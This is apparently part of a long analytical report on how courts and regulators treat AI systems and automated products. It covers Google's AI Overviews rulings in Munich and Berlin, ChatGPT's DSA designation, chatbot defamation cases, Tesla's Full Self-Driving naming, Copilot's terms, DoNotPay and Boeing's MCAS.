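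The court asked whether a reasonable user would think Google had taken responsibility for the content. The overview answered the user's question directly, in its own words and under its own headings, and then gave advice. Google had chosen to add the AI to its search engine, and only Google could influence the algorithms. Above all, none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious companies, so the claim of a connection came from Google's system.

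That last reason is the most persuasive, because it should convince even someone who thinks a summary is just another kind of search result. A summary that accurately repeated a false accusation from a website would be a harder case.

The court also found that the usual reasons for protecting search engines did not apply. Google can compare its own overview with the pages behind it, even though it can't investigate every website it links to. People can use the internet without overviews, since the links already help them find what they need. The publishers could not sue the linked websites over a claim those websites had never made, so if Google had to correct only obvious errors, people harmed by less obvious ones would have nobody to hold responsible. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

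### Why links did not protect Google

Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that this might be true, but people are usually liable for a false statement even if a reader could disprove it with more research. German courts already apply this rule to magazine covers, because many people read only the headline. The overview made sense by itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had little reason to check it.

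The court added that overviews would be much less useful if everyone considered them unreliable and had to open every link. This is a strong argument against any company that advertises its answers as a way to save time and later blames users for not reading the sources. It also fits Pew's finding that people hardly ever open the sources in an AI summary. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) adds that an invented claim has no source for the user to check.

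The court suggested that Google might have to check a statement only after someone complains, but it did not need to decide this because the publishers had complained. After a complaint, Google could not check only for obvious violations. In *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the law firm Grünecker says it thinks this duty may matter more to search companies than the question of whose words the statements are.

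So the judgment sets no maximum error rate. Under the court's more lenient suggestion, Google could make many mistakes and still comply if it corrected them when people complained. That reasonably protects a publisher, who can find and report the false statement, but it would do little for a patient who had already taken ibuprofen with warfarin because of a wrong overview.

Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reports that Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal and said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors". Techdirt reports that Google also says the overwhelming majority of its overviews are accurate. That may well be true, but high average accuracy doesn't help a shop whose customers keep reading that it is a scam. A higher court could overturn the injunction.

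### A Berlin court accepts the search label

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took nearly the opposite view of the same feature. A company in a perfume group had asked the court to stop Google from naming its brands when people asked for cheaper imitations, both in the overviews and in AI Mode, where users can ask follow-up questions. The court rejected the request (LG Berlin II, 2026).

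The court held that a reasonably attentive user would recognise the AI features as merely a new format for search results and would not expect Google to create its own content, so Google does not need to distance itself from the text. The court thought this would be true even if the AI did not expressly refer to its source. It also held that Google does not determine what the answers contain, because that depends on what other people have published.

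The two courts answered different questions. In the Berlin case, the perfume company had to show under European trademark law that Google was using the brand names in its own commercial communication. The Munich publishers had to show that Google had made unlawful statements about them. Nobody in the Berlin case complained that the AI had invented a connection, since other websites did compare the imitations with the originals. A court could hold Google responsible for a false accusation but not for an accurate list of perfumes without contradicting itself.

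The two courts' views on control are much harder to reconcile. The Munich judges stressed that only Google can influence the algorithms, whereas the Berlin judges found that Google has no decisive influence on the result. Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and warns that companies might restrict too much if courts attributed every answer to them. That concern is fair, but the Munich court's account of control is more convincing because, although Google doesn't choose each sentence, it designs the system that does, and nobody else can fix that system.

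Both courts relied on their own idea of what a sensible user would think. This gave the product frame considerable influence in Berlin, where the court inferred that users would see the text as part of Google's search engine because Google presented it that way.

### The Commission calls ChatGPT a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA, although the product is best known as an assistant. Search engines in this category have stricter duties than ordinary ones.

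Article 3(j) of the DSA defines an online search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject. The results may come "in any format", so a written answer can count as well as a list of links. Vermeulen and Lemoine argued in 2023 that web access would bring ChatGPT within this definition. ChatGPT has since added search, and people can make it their browser's default search engine. Since 2024, OpenAI has treated it in its transparency reports as subject to the DSA's general rules for search engines.

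The threshold for the stricter category is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million, about three and a half times as many. That figure leaves out people who use ChatGPT only for conversation.

The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it doesn't always search the web before answering. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. The Commission took a similar approach to Snapchat, which it designated because of its social network, not its messaging service. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that ChatGPT's chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, but the question is open.

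Whether courts and regulators hold AI search and chatbots to different standards could matter to a patient asking about warfarin. ChatGPT might search the web to answer one question and answer the next from what it learned in training. The patient would see both answers in the same window and might not notice the difference, so it would be odd if the stricter duties covered only one of them.

OpenAI must comply within four months of the Commission's notification, which means "by January 2027" according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It must assess and reduce the risks of its service spreading illegal content or harming minors, elections, fundamental rights, public security and users' physical and mental well-being. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that it must undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data, and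 publish a repository of its advertisements.

None of these duties sets a maximum error rate. If ChatGPT did as badly on voting questions before a European election as it did before the American midterms, OpenAI would have to consider the risk and take reasonable measures, but the Act does not specify whether one wrong answer in ten is too many.

The duties may still improve reliability indirectly, because they help outsiders measure it. Researchers vetted by the authorities can request data about serious risks, and others can collect publicly accessible data from ChatGPT's interface. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this kind of access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take visitors away from news sites. Researchers could study wrong medical answers in the same way.

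### How the same product can be a search engine and a speaker

The Munich court held that a particular text was Google's own statement, and refused to let Google use the search label to avoid responsibility for it. The Commission used the label to impose duties on OpenAI, after deciding that ChatGPT lets people search the web. The decisions are compatible because the court did not deny that Google runs a search engine, and the Commission did not decide who is responsible for each sentence ChatGPT produces.

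OpenAI therefore can't assume that its new status will protect it from a claim like the Munich publishers', because the DSA's duties to manage risk apply whether or not a company is liable for a particular piece of content. Under the Munich court's reasoning, ChatGPT might be easier to treat as a speaker than Google's overviews, which at least appear above a list of links.

A company could try to present its chatbot as an assistant to avoid the duties of a large search engine, and as a search engine to avoid liability for false statements. The Commission has already rejected the first argument in substance, since it looked at what ChatGPT does. The Berlin ruling suggests the second could still succeed, at least in trademark cases.

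### The airline that answered for its chatbot

Moffatt v. Air Canada, decided in February 2024, concerned a chatbot's answer about the airline's own rules. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. He did, but the airline refused the discount because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

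Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for information from its chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the company had to take reasonable care to make the information there accurate. Air Canada hadn't explained how the chatbot worked, but the tribunal could decide the case without that information.

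The chatbot's answer had also linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. The Munich court later reached a similar conclusion about links. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned an easy case. Air Canada wrote the policy, so it knew the right answer and could have tested the chatbot against it. A company whose chatbot answers questions on any subject can't check every answer in advance, although it could test common questions about medicines.

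### When a warning helped OpenAI

OpenAI won a defamation case partly because its product had warned the user. In 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving a gun rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. ChatGPT wrongly answered that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling from the foundation. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit, as Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* explains.

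OpenAI first asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing, among other things, that Riehl could not have understood the statement as defamatory. Georgia judge Tracie Cason let the case continue in January 2024 (Brown and Hummel, 2024, *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*). In May 2025, after seeing the evidence, she ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

Her ruling had several independent grounds. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because OpenAI warned users about errors and ChatGPT had told him it could not open the link he gave it. Riehl also had reason to doubt the answer, soon found that it was false, and never published it. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, and he conceded that he had suffered no actual loss.

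Other companies should be careful about treating the case as proof that a disclaimer works, because OpenAI would probably have won without its general warning. Nobody believed the statement, and it did no measurable damage. The most useful warning was also unusually specific, since ChatGPT had said it couldn't read the document it then summarised. A patient who asks about warfarin and gets a confident answer has neither Riehl's background knowledge nor a warning about that particular answer.

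### What a disclaimer can do in law

The legal effect of a disclaimer depends on who reads it and who is harmed. In a defamation case, a disclaimer can change how a reader understands the statement, which is why it helped OpenAI. The defence weakens if readers still take the statement as fact and act on it.

Disclaimers in terms of use work differently because they are part of a contract. They may limit what the user can claim from the company, subject to consumer law, but they can't normally bind someone who never agreed to them. A clause like Microsoft's, which makes users solely responsible for Copilot's actions, would not stop a defamed publisher from suing Microsoft. For physical injuries in the EU, the Product Liability Directive makes such clauses ineffective even against users.

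The Munich ruling leaves it unclear how much a warning next to the answer would help Google. The court relied partly on the absence of any hint that the overview was unreliable, so a clear notice might help. But the court's remark about usefulness suggests that a routine warning might not be enough, particularly if the overview still answered "Yes" when asked whether a shop was a scam.

Judges may also assume that warnings work better than the behavioural evidence suggests. In the trial with medical students, for example, the warning had no detectable effect on their decisions. A court that assumes a warning made a reader cautious may be describing how people should react rather than how they do. This is less of a problem in cases like Walters, where the court knows what the reader did.

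### The American cases still in progress

American courts allowed two defamation cases over Google's AI to move forward in 2026, but neither ruling decided whether Google was liable. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused on 24 July to dismiss a claim by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. Starbuck alleges that Bard, the predecessor of Google's Gemini, spread false accusations of sexual assault about him and linked him to a white supremacist, according to Claims Journal (2026). Adams described the dispute as "a new frontier for defamation law".

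At this stage, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they could support a claim. Starbuck still has to prove his case. Walters also got past this stage before losing, so the ruling is weak evidence of how the case will end.

The other case is closer to the one in Munich because it involves an AI Overview. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleges that Google falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. In January 2026, a federal judge ruled that Google had waited too long to move the case out of state court. Wolf River had told Google in March 2025 that defamation had cost it $24.7 million in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). If Wolf River can prove that loss, it will have shown financial harm, which Walters did not.

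Section 230 could still matter in such cases, but it fits badly when a company's own model writes the disputed sentence. In Bouck, a case about advertising on social media, a court let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools could make the platform a "creator" of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) stresses that the court made no factual findings and that the decision doesn't bind other courts.

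| Decision | What it mainly turned on | Whether the frame or a warning helped the company |
|---|---|---|
| Munich, AI Overviews | Function: the system made a claim that no source contained | No |
| Berlin, AI Overviews and AI Mode | Label and presentation: users would see search results | Yes |
| Commission, ChatGPT | Function: it searches the web for enough users | No, the search label brought duties |
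| Moffatt | Function and harm: a customer relied on the company's information and lost money | No |
| Walters | Warning, lack of fault and lack of harm | Yes, in part |
| Starbuck | Whether the allegations could support a claim | Undecided |
| Wolf River | A missed deadline for changing courts | Undecided |

The Berlin decision is the only one here in which framing the product as search clearly helped the company, and nobody in that case had complained of a false statement. The decision therefore offers little support to a company that wants protection from its own system's mistakes.

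### Who answers when an agent acts

Courts have said less about AI systems that send emails, buy things or renew prescriptions. In law, an agent is traditionally a person or company with authority to act for someone else, such as a broker who signs a contract for a client. Software is not a legal person, so a company does not create that relationship by calling its product an agent. Responsibility has to fall on the user, the business that deploys the system or the developer.

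For purchases, liability often falls on the user first. Most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which software can form a contract that no person has reviewed. If a patient's AI agent orders warfarin and ibuprofen, the patient may therefore owe the pharmacy for both. Whether the developer must repay the patient, or compensate them for a bleed from taking the drugs together, is a separate question.

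Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability in California by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The Canadian tribunal rejected much the same argument in Moffatt. A company can still argue that it was not careless or that someone else caused the damage, so California's law does not decide how developers, businesses and users should share the blame.

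The American employment case Mobley v. Workday shows how function can matter more than a company's description of itself. Job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminated against them. Workday argued that it only supplied software to employers. In July 2024, a federal judge allowed a claim to proceed that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because its software allegedly took part in deciding whom to reject. "Agent" here meant the company, not its software. At that early stage, the applicants still had to prove their claims.

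A 2025 German copyright ruling suggests that responsibility could also be divided according to who controls the output. The court held that the operator of a language model is liable for infringing outputs because the operator controls them (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). Control can pass to a user who provokes the output, but not to one who enters a simple prompt. An appeal is listed at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

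Applied to agents, this idea would make the developer responsible if a patient asked for "my usual medicines" and the agent mistakenly added ibuprofen. A patient who deliberately tricked the agent into ordering a forbidden drug would have a much weaker claim. The idea comes from copyright law and applies here only by analogy, but it is fairer than making the user responsible for every action, because an ordinary user can't inspect or repair the agent.

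Techdirt reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier fears liability like that in the Munich case could make many agents unprofitable, including AI doctors and lawyers. The Munich injunction alone doesn't justify that fear, because it required no damages and concerned statements that Google had failed to correct after a complaint. Actions are a harder problem for developers, since a correction can't undo a payment or a dose a patient has already taken. If compensation becomes too expensive, a company could make its agent more reliable, require approval before risky actions, or withdraw it. It could also only rename the agent an assistant, but the Munich court and the Commission both considered what the product did rather than how it was described.

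## What happened when products were relabelled

Some companies have overstated what their products could do, and others have understated it. Tesla and Microsoft did both at once by describing the same product differently to different audiences.

### Tesla's two descriptions of one system

Tesla's Autopilot came as standard in its newer cars, while Full Self-Driving cost extra. With either, the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Yet according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla's website said the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

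Tesla described Full Self-Driving much more modestly to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), linking it to SAE Level 2 in letters from late 2020. The DMV's rules for autonomous vehicles start at Level 3, where the car drives itself but a person must take over when prompted.

Companies testing cars at Level 3 or above needed a permit and had to report how often their test drivers took over. Tesla had a permit, but these rules didn't cover its customers' driving as long as Full Self-Driving counted as Level 2. As with Whoop's wristband, the product's category affected whether outsiders saw any evidence of its reliability.

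This became important when Tesla began giving a test version, or "beta", to selected customers. In November 2020 Tesla told the DMV that only a "small handful" of customers had it. By September 2021 about 2,000 reportedly did.

### Why design intent could have put Tesla in a stricter category

SAE's standard, J3016, bases a feature's level on what the maker designed it to do eventually. Under section 8.2 of the 2021 edition, it is wrong to classify a feature designed for Level 4 as Level 2 just because a test driver supervises it. The rule makes sense because nearly every company developing a driverless car starts with a person ready to take the wheel. If that person's presence made the car Level 2, a law on testing autonomous vehicles with a driver would apply to nobody.

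In JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021), a short version of their longer paper, Widen and Koopman applied the rule to Tesla. They compared the definition of Level 4 with Tesla's own website:

| What Level 4 requires | What Tesla wrote about Full Self-Driving |
|---|---|
| Sustained driving | "short and long distance trips" |
| A set of conditions in which the system works | "almost all circumstances" |
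| The car does all the driving and handles failures, without expecting a person to step in | "no action required by the person in the driver's seat" |
| Design intent | "designed to be able to conduct" |

Widen and Koopman concluded that Tesla's beta was a Level 4 test, or at least Level 3 if Tesla expected drivers to handle failures. Either level would have made the cars autonomous vehicles under California's rules. Those rules let a company's employees, contractors and "designees" test such cars, but a designee has to drive the company's car, and Tesla's customers were driving their own. Widen and Koopman therefore argued that Tesla had released an autonomous vehicle to the public without the required permit, because the beta did not qualify as legal testing.

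They also read Tesla's released emails to the DMV and found that the company had chosen its words carefully. In one letter, Tesla wrote that a feature "continues to firmly root the vehicle in SAE Level 2 capability", which is vaguer than calling the feature Level 2. In another, it classified the "final release" as Level 2, which left the beta's level open. Tesla also promised not to deploy any autonomous feature without a permit, but it might not have considered a beta test a deployment.

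According to this argument, either Tesla intended the car to drive itself and should have followed the rules for autonomous vehicles, or it had no such intention and the name "Full Self-Driving" misled the people who paid for it.

Tesla had a partial answer, because the same web page said that unsupervised driving was still in the future and depended on the system becoming far more reliable than human drivers. A buyer who read the whole page would have learned that the car couldn't yet do what its name implied. This is a better defence against the charge of misleading buyers than against the classification, since the design-intent rule also covers unfinished systems.

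In *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2021), law professor Bryant Walker Smith reached a similar conclusion with more qualifications. He distinguished the level of automation a developer assumes its system can achieve now from the level it hopes to achieve. He agreed with Tesla that Full Self-Driving was currently a driver aid, but argued that, given the company's ambitions, it was an automated driving system that Tesla was using customers to develop. He compared the system to a child who can drive a car, but perhaps not safely.

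Smith thought Tesla had designated its customers as testers, so he wanted the DMV to apply its testing rules. He also pointed out that relying on section 8.2 was legally weak because the edition of J3016 cited in California's regulations didn't contain the sentence about test drivers. Widen and Koopman therefore had a stronger argument about how engineers should classify the system than about what California law clearly required in 2021.

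The design-intent rule is a form of the declared-purpose view. It imposes stricter duties on a company that announces a driverless car, even before the car works, whereas a wristband maker can escape duties by promising less. The rule doesn't measure reliability. As Widen and Koopman acknowledge, a car can qualify as Level 4 without being especially competent or safe.

### The ruling that the names misled

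The DMV eventually challenged Tesla's advertising and made Tesla change the product's name to fit its modest legal category. Widen and Koopman had wanted the category changed to fit the ambitious name instead.

The California DMV filed accusations against Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences in November 2023, and an administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025. On 16 December 2025, the DMV adopted the judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law.

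Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* reports that the judge found the name "Full Self-Driving" to be "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". The judge did not find "Autopilot" plainly false, but found that a reasonable person could take it to mean that the car didn't need their constant attention. Tesla had long argued that the name refers to aircraft autopilots, which do need a pilot. But most car buyers have never flown a plane, and nearly half of drivers in the 2018 telephone survey thought "Autopilot" made it safe to let go of the wheel.

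Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and that the case violated its right to free speech, according to Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). It also argued that no reasonable person would take "Full Self-Driving" literally, even though it charged thousands of dollars for the feature. In *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving*, Smith (2025) documents that developers, including Tesla, and regulators agree that "self-driving" correctly describes only a system whose user doesn't need to pay attention.

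Tesla's better argument was that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that they don't make the car autonomous. It made this argument in a court filing quoted in KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026), adding that the DMV had called no consumer witnesses and had relied almost entirely on one law professor.

The missing witnesses are a fair criticism, because a buyer who was never confused lost nothing through the name. But the judge also considered surveys of people who had seen Tesla's claims. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* (2026) reports that a poll by Tesla's own expert found that the names had at least partly confused about a third of buyers. Electrek is openly critical of Tesla, but if the figure is right, a large minority of buyers were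 confused despite the repeated warnings.

### What Tesla changed in response

The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and sales licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before suspending sales. DMV director Steve Gordon said he was asking Tesla to brand its cars properly "as they've done in other markets", according to Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*.

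On 17 February 2026, the California DMV announced that Tesla had complied. According to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. It had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

Tesla changed what customers could buy as well as the wording. In January it withdrew Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada and replaced the one-time $8,000 purchase of Full Self-Driving with a $99 monthly subscription, according to Electrek. But the DMV had objected to the advertising and did not require Tesla to make the system more reliable. In its February announcement, the agency still wrote that cars with the features it had examined "cannot now" operate as autonomous vehicles.

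Tesla sued the DMV over the ruling in a complaint dated 13 February, four days before the announcement. *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* (heise online, 2026) reports that Tesla wants the court to overturn the finding of false advertising. A company can reasonably accept a rule to keep its licence while arguing in court that the rule is wrong, though Electrek finds Tesla's position contradictory. The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

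In October 2026, Tesla began calling its driving system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites but kept the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Tesla was seeking approval for the system in Europe at the time.

Schock (2026), in *Tesla nennt FSD in Europa jetzt „Assisted Driving“*, reports that nobody had confirmed any change to the cars' software alongside the new name. The European version already differed from the American one, though. When Dutch regulators approved it in April, they stressed that it was more restrictive and that a car using it "is not self-driving". Schock also reports that Germany's transport ministry wanted to cap how far the system could exceed the speed limit. That condition would change how the car behaves, which a new name alone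 can't do.

### Whether "(Supervised)" made drivers supervise

No published study seems to isolate the effect of the word "(Supervised)" on driver behaviour. The word makes the name more accurate, but nobody knows whether it makes drivers pay more attention.

Crash reports can't show whether adding "(Supervised)" to the name of Tesla's Full Self-Driving made drivers supervise it better. In October 2025, federal safety regulators opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas after connecting 58 incidents to the system, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Electrek. The investigation focuses on cars that ran red lights or drove into opposing lanes. Tesla had already changed the name by then, so the change didn't prevent every failure of supervision, but there might have been more incidents without it. A useful comparison would need the miles driven with the system before and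 after the change, and would have to separate the effect of the new name from that of software updates.

Some drivers grew less careful with Volvo's Pilot Assist even though it also had a modest name, which is a reason to doubt that adding "(Supervised)" makes drivers more careful. A driver reads the label when subscribing, but learns from driving every day that letting attention slip usually has no consequences.

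Tesla's European rename would allow a better test. If the software stayed the same when the name changed, the company could compare how often its cars warned inattentive drivers in the weeks before and after. It would have to check that drivers had noticed the new name, because the name can change on a website without changing on the car's screen. Comparing Europe with the United States would be much less useful, since the software, roads and drivers all differ.

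### How juries and courts treated the crashes

Telling drivers to supervise has partly protected Tesla in court. The company won two jury trials in California in 2023, one over a crash into the central reservation of a city street and one over a death. Fortune (2023) reports that in the fatal case, Tesla's lawyer argued that only someone in the car could have turned the wheel so sharply. A jury that accepts this has no reason to decide whether the name "Autopilot" made the driver careless.

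In the case Tesla lost, the driver was plainly not supervising the car. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection and hit Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside a parked SUV, killing Benavides Leon.

In August 2025, jurors found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. They awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

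Tesla has appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that a company shouldn't face punitive damages when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. The appeal was still pending after both groups filed briefs in July.

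The objection to the punitive damages has some force, since they are almost five times the compensation. But the division of responsibility seems sensible, because the driver chose to look for his phone and Tesla chose the system's name and safeguards. Holding the driver wholly responsible would have made him a moral crumple zone for the company's choices. We can't tell from the percentages how much the jurors blamed the marketing and how much the design, so we can't use the verdict to work out what the name "Autopilot" cost Tesla.

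Later settlements have left fewer chances to find out. Electrek counted at least four in the six months after the verdict. Tesla also settled a suit over a fatal 2023 crash involving Full Self-Driving (Claims Journal, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*, 2026). In September 2026, it settled a case about a car on Autopilot that hit a parked fire truck, avoiding a jury trial over marketing claims (Lambert, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, 2026).

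Buyers who believe they overpaid have had trouble suing as a group. In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let thousands of Californian customers sue Tesla together. The customers say Tesla misled them by stating on its website that its cars had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. The judges found that the customers couldn't show they had all seen the statement, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court did not decide whether the statement was false, and the customers have asked the full court to reconsider, Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports.

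The DMV could act against the advertising as a whole, but private customers may each have to prove what they read, because different buyers see different parts of a company's marketing. That is hardly worth the cost for a feature that sells for $99 a month.

### Copilot as entertainment and as a tool for work

Microsoft's contract described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only" while the company was selling the Copilot brand for office work.

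Microsoft had excluded its Microsoft 365 Copilot apps and services from the terms unless a particular one adopted them, but many people who discovered the clause thought it covered everything called Copilot. Office Watch's *Microsoft Calls Copilot "Entertainment Only" While Selling It as a Productivity Tool* explains that business customers have separate agreements, but blames Microsoft for the confusion because it didn't mention in the heading that the terms were for individuals.

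The distinction only partly resolves the contradiction, because individuals also have work to do. By August 2026, Microsoft was telling people with personal accounts that Copilot "helps you move from idea to finished work" and offering them help in Word, Excel and Outlook. A self-employed bookkeeper reading that would not expect Copilot to be an entertainment product.

The history partly supports Microsoft's explanation that the wording was left over from Copilot's time as a search companion. According to ITPro, versions of the terms going back to 2023 had already described the online services as "for entertainment purposes". But when Microsoft rewrote the terms in October 2025, it added the word "only" along with sections on shopping and on actions that Copilot takes for the user, so the disclaimer became stricter as the product took on more serious tasks. An old phrase can survive a rewrite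 by accident, but that doesn't account for the stricter wording, and entertainment is an odd description of a search tool anyway.

Other AI companies warned people without denying the purpose of their products. ITPro reports that OpenAI and xAI ask users not to treat the output as their only source of truth or as professional advice, and that Anthropic warns that Claude's answers may be inaccurate. These warnings are also easy to ignore, but they are compatible with how people use the products.

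In its August transparency note, Microsoft lists practical uses such as research and shopping, and encourages people to review all content before acting on it. This description is more honest, but it still leaves individuals to find the mistakes, and the evidence on search summaries and coding agents suggests that many people won't find them.

The entertainment clause probably had little effect on how people used Copilot. It had been in the terms for months before it attracted much attention, and it could hardly have made people more careful if they had never read it. Its only plausible function was legal, and Microsoft stopped defending the wording as soon as the public noticed it.

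### A robot lawyer that nobody had tested against a lawyer

Tesla and Microsoft each combined an ambitious description with a modest one, but the American company DoNotPay is closer to a simple case of overstatement. It began in 2015 as a chatbot for contesting parking tickets and later advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". It told customers they could sue for assault without a lawyer and produce valid legal documents in no time.

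The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in September 2024 that DoNotPay had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's and had not hired any lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. One feature was supposed to search a small firm's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address, but the FTC alleged that it didn't work.

People who buy a letter template know that it may not fit their case, but they expect a lawyer to advise them on whether to sue at all. Calling the software a lawyer could therefore lead customers to attempt legal action without a human lawyer, who might have noticed a bad document. DoNotPay's terms described the product more modestly, stating that it wasn't a law firm and didn't give legal advice.

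In February 2025, the FTC finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and inform people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal services. The order also prohibits the company from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. DoNotPay settled without admitting the allegations.

That last requirement is a sensible way to connect a product's framing with its reliability. A company can use the ambitious description if tests support it, and otherwise must claim less. But the requirement doesn't make the company improve its documents. DoNotPay could comply by dropping the comparison with lawyers and selling the same letters. That would protect customers only if the new description led them to use the letters for simpler cases or get them checked.

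### How Boeing made a new function sound familiar

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator and trained professionals rely on an understated description. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings activated it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

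In September 2020, the Democratic majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published their final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*. It includes the record of a June 2013 meeting where Boeing employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact". They proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, a system that earlier 737s already had, while still calling it MCAS inside the company.

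An engineer could reasonably have called the new function an extension of the older one, because both ran on the flight control computers and moved the same part of the tail. But that description hid the difference that mattered to pilots, which was that the new function could repeatedly force the nose down after a single sensor failed.

Boeing had a financial reason to avoid extra training because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator sessions to move to the MAX. In 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. According to the House report, the FAA officials responsible for training didn't know that Boeing had since made the system much more powerful.

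The pilots were the safeguard, much as the pharmacist is for a copilot's drafts, but many of them didn't know that MCAS existed. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that a crew would react to a malfunction within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and considered the result catastrophic. Describing MCAS as part of something familiar therefore deprived crews of information they needed to react as quickly as Boeing assumed.

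The House staff found strong evidence of what Boeing's employees hoped the description would achieve, but it can't establish exactly what the FAA would have demanded if Boeing had presented MCAS as new. The description was one cause among several, and the report also criticises the single sensor and the FAA's practice of delegating checks to Boeing's own employees. Still, the description worked against safety, which modest framing is supposed to avoid doing, by making a risky function seem to need less attention.

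Before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing changed the MCAS software to compare readings from two sensors, activate only once per event and leave pilots enough control to overpower it. The FAA also required simulator training. These changes made a failure less likely and improved the crew's chance of handling one, which renaming MCAS could not have done.

### How each mismatch came to light

In all four cases, the mismatch lasted for years, and outsiders did much of the work of exposing it.

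| Product | What the description affected | What it didn't change | Who exposed the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving | Buyers' expectations and the rules for testing | The driver's duty to supervise | Academics who read released emails, then the DMV, which ruled nine years after Tesla introduced the name |
| Consumer Copilot | Possibly Microsoft's liability for bad advice | How often Copilot was wrong | Users who read the terms, about three years after similar wording first appeared |
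| DoNotPay | What customers thought they could do without a lawyer | The quality of the documents | A paralegal who tried the service in 2023, then the FTC |
| MCAS | Pilot training and the regulator's attention | The software's power to push the nose down | Investigators and journalists after the 2018 crash, then Congress |

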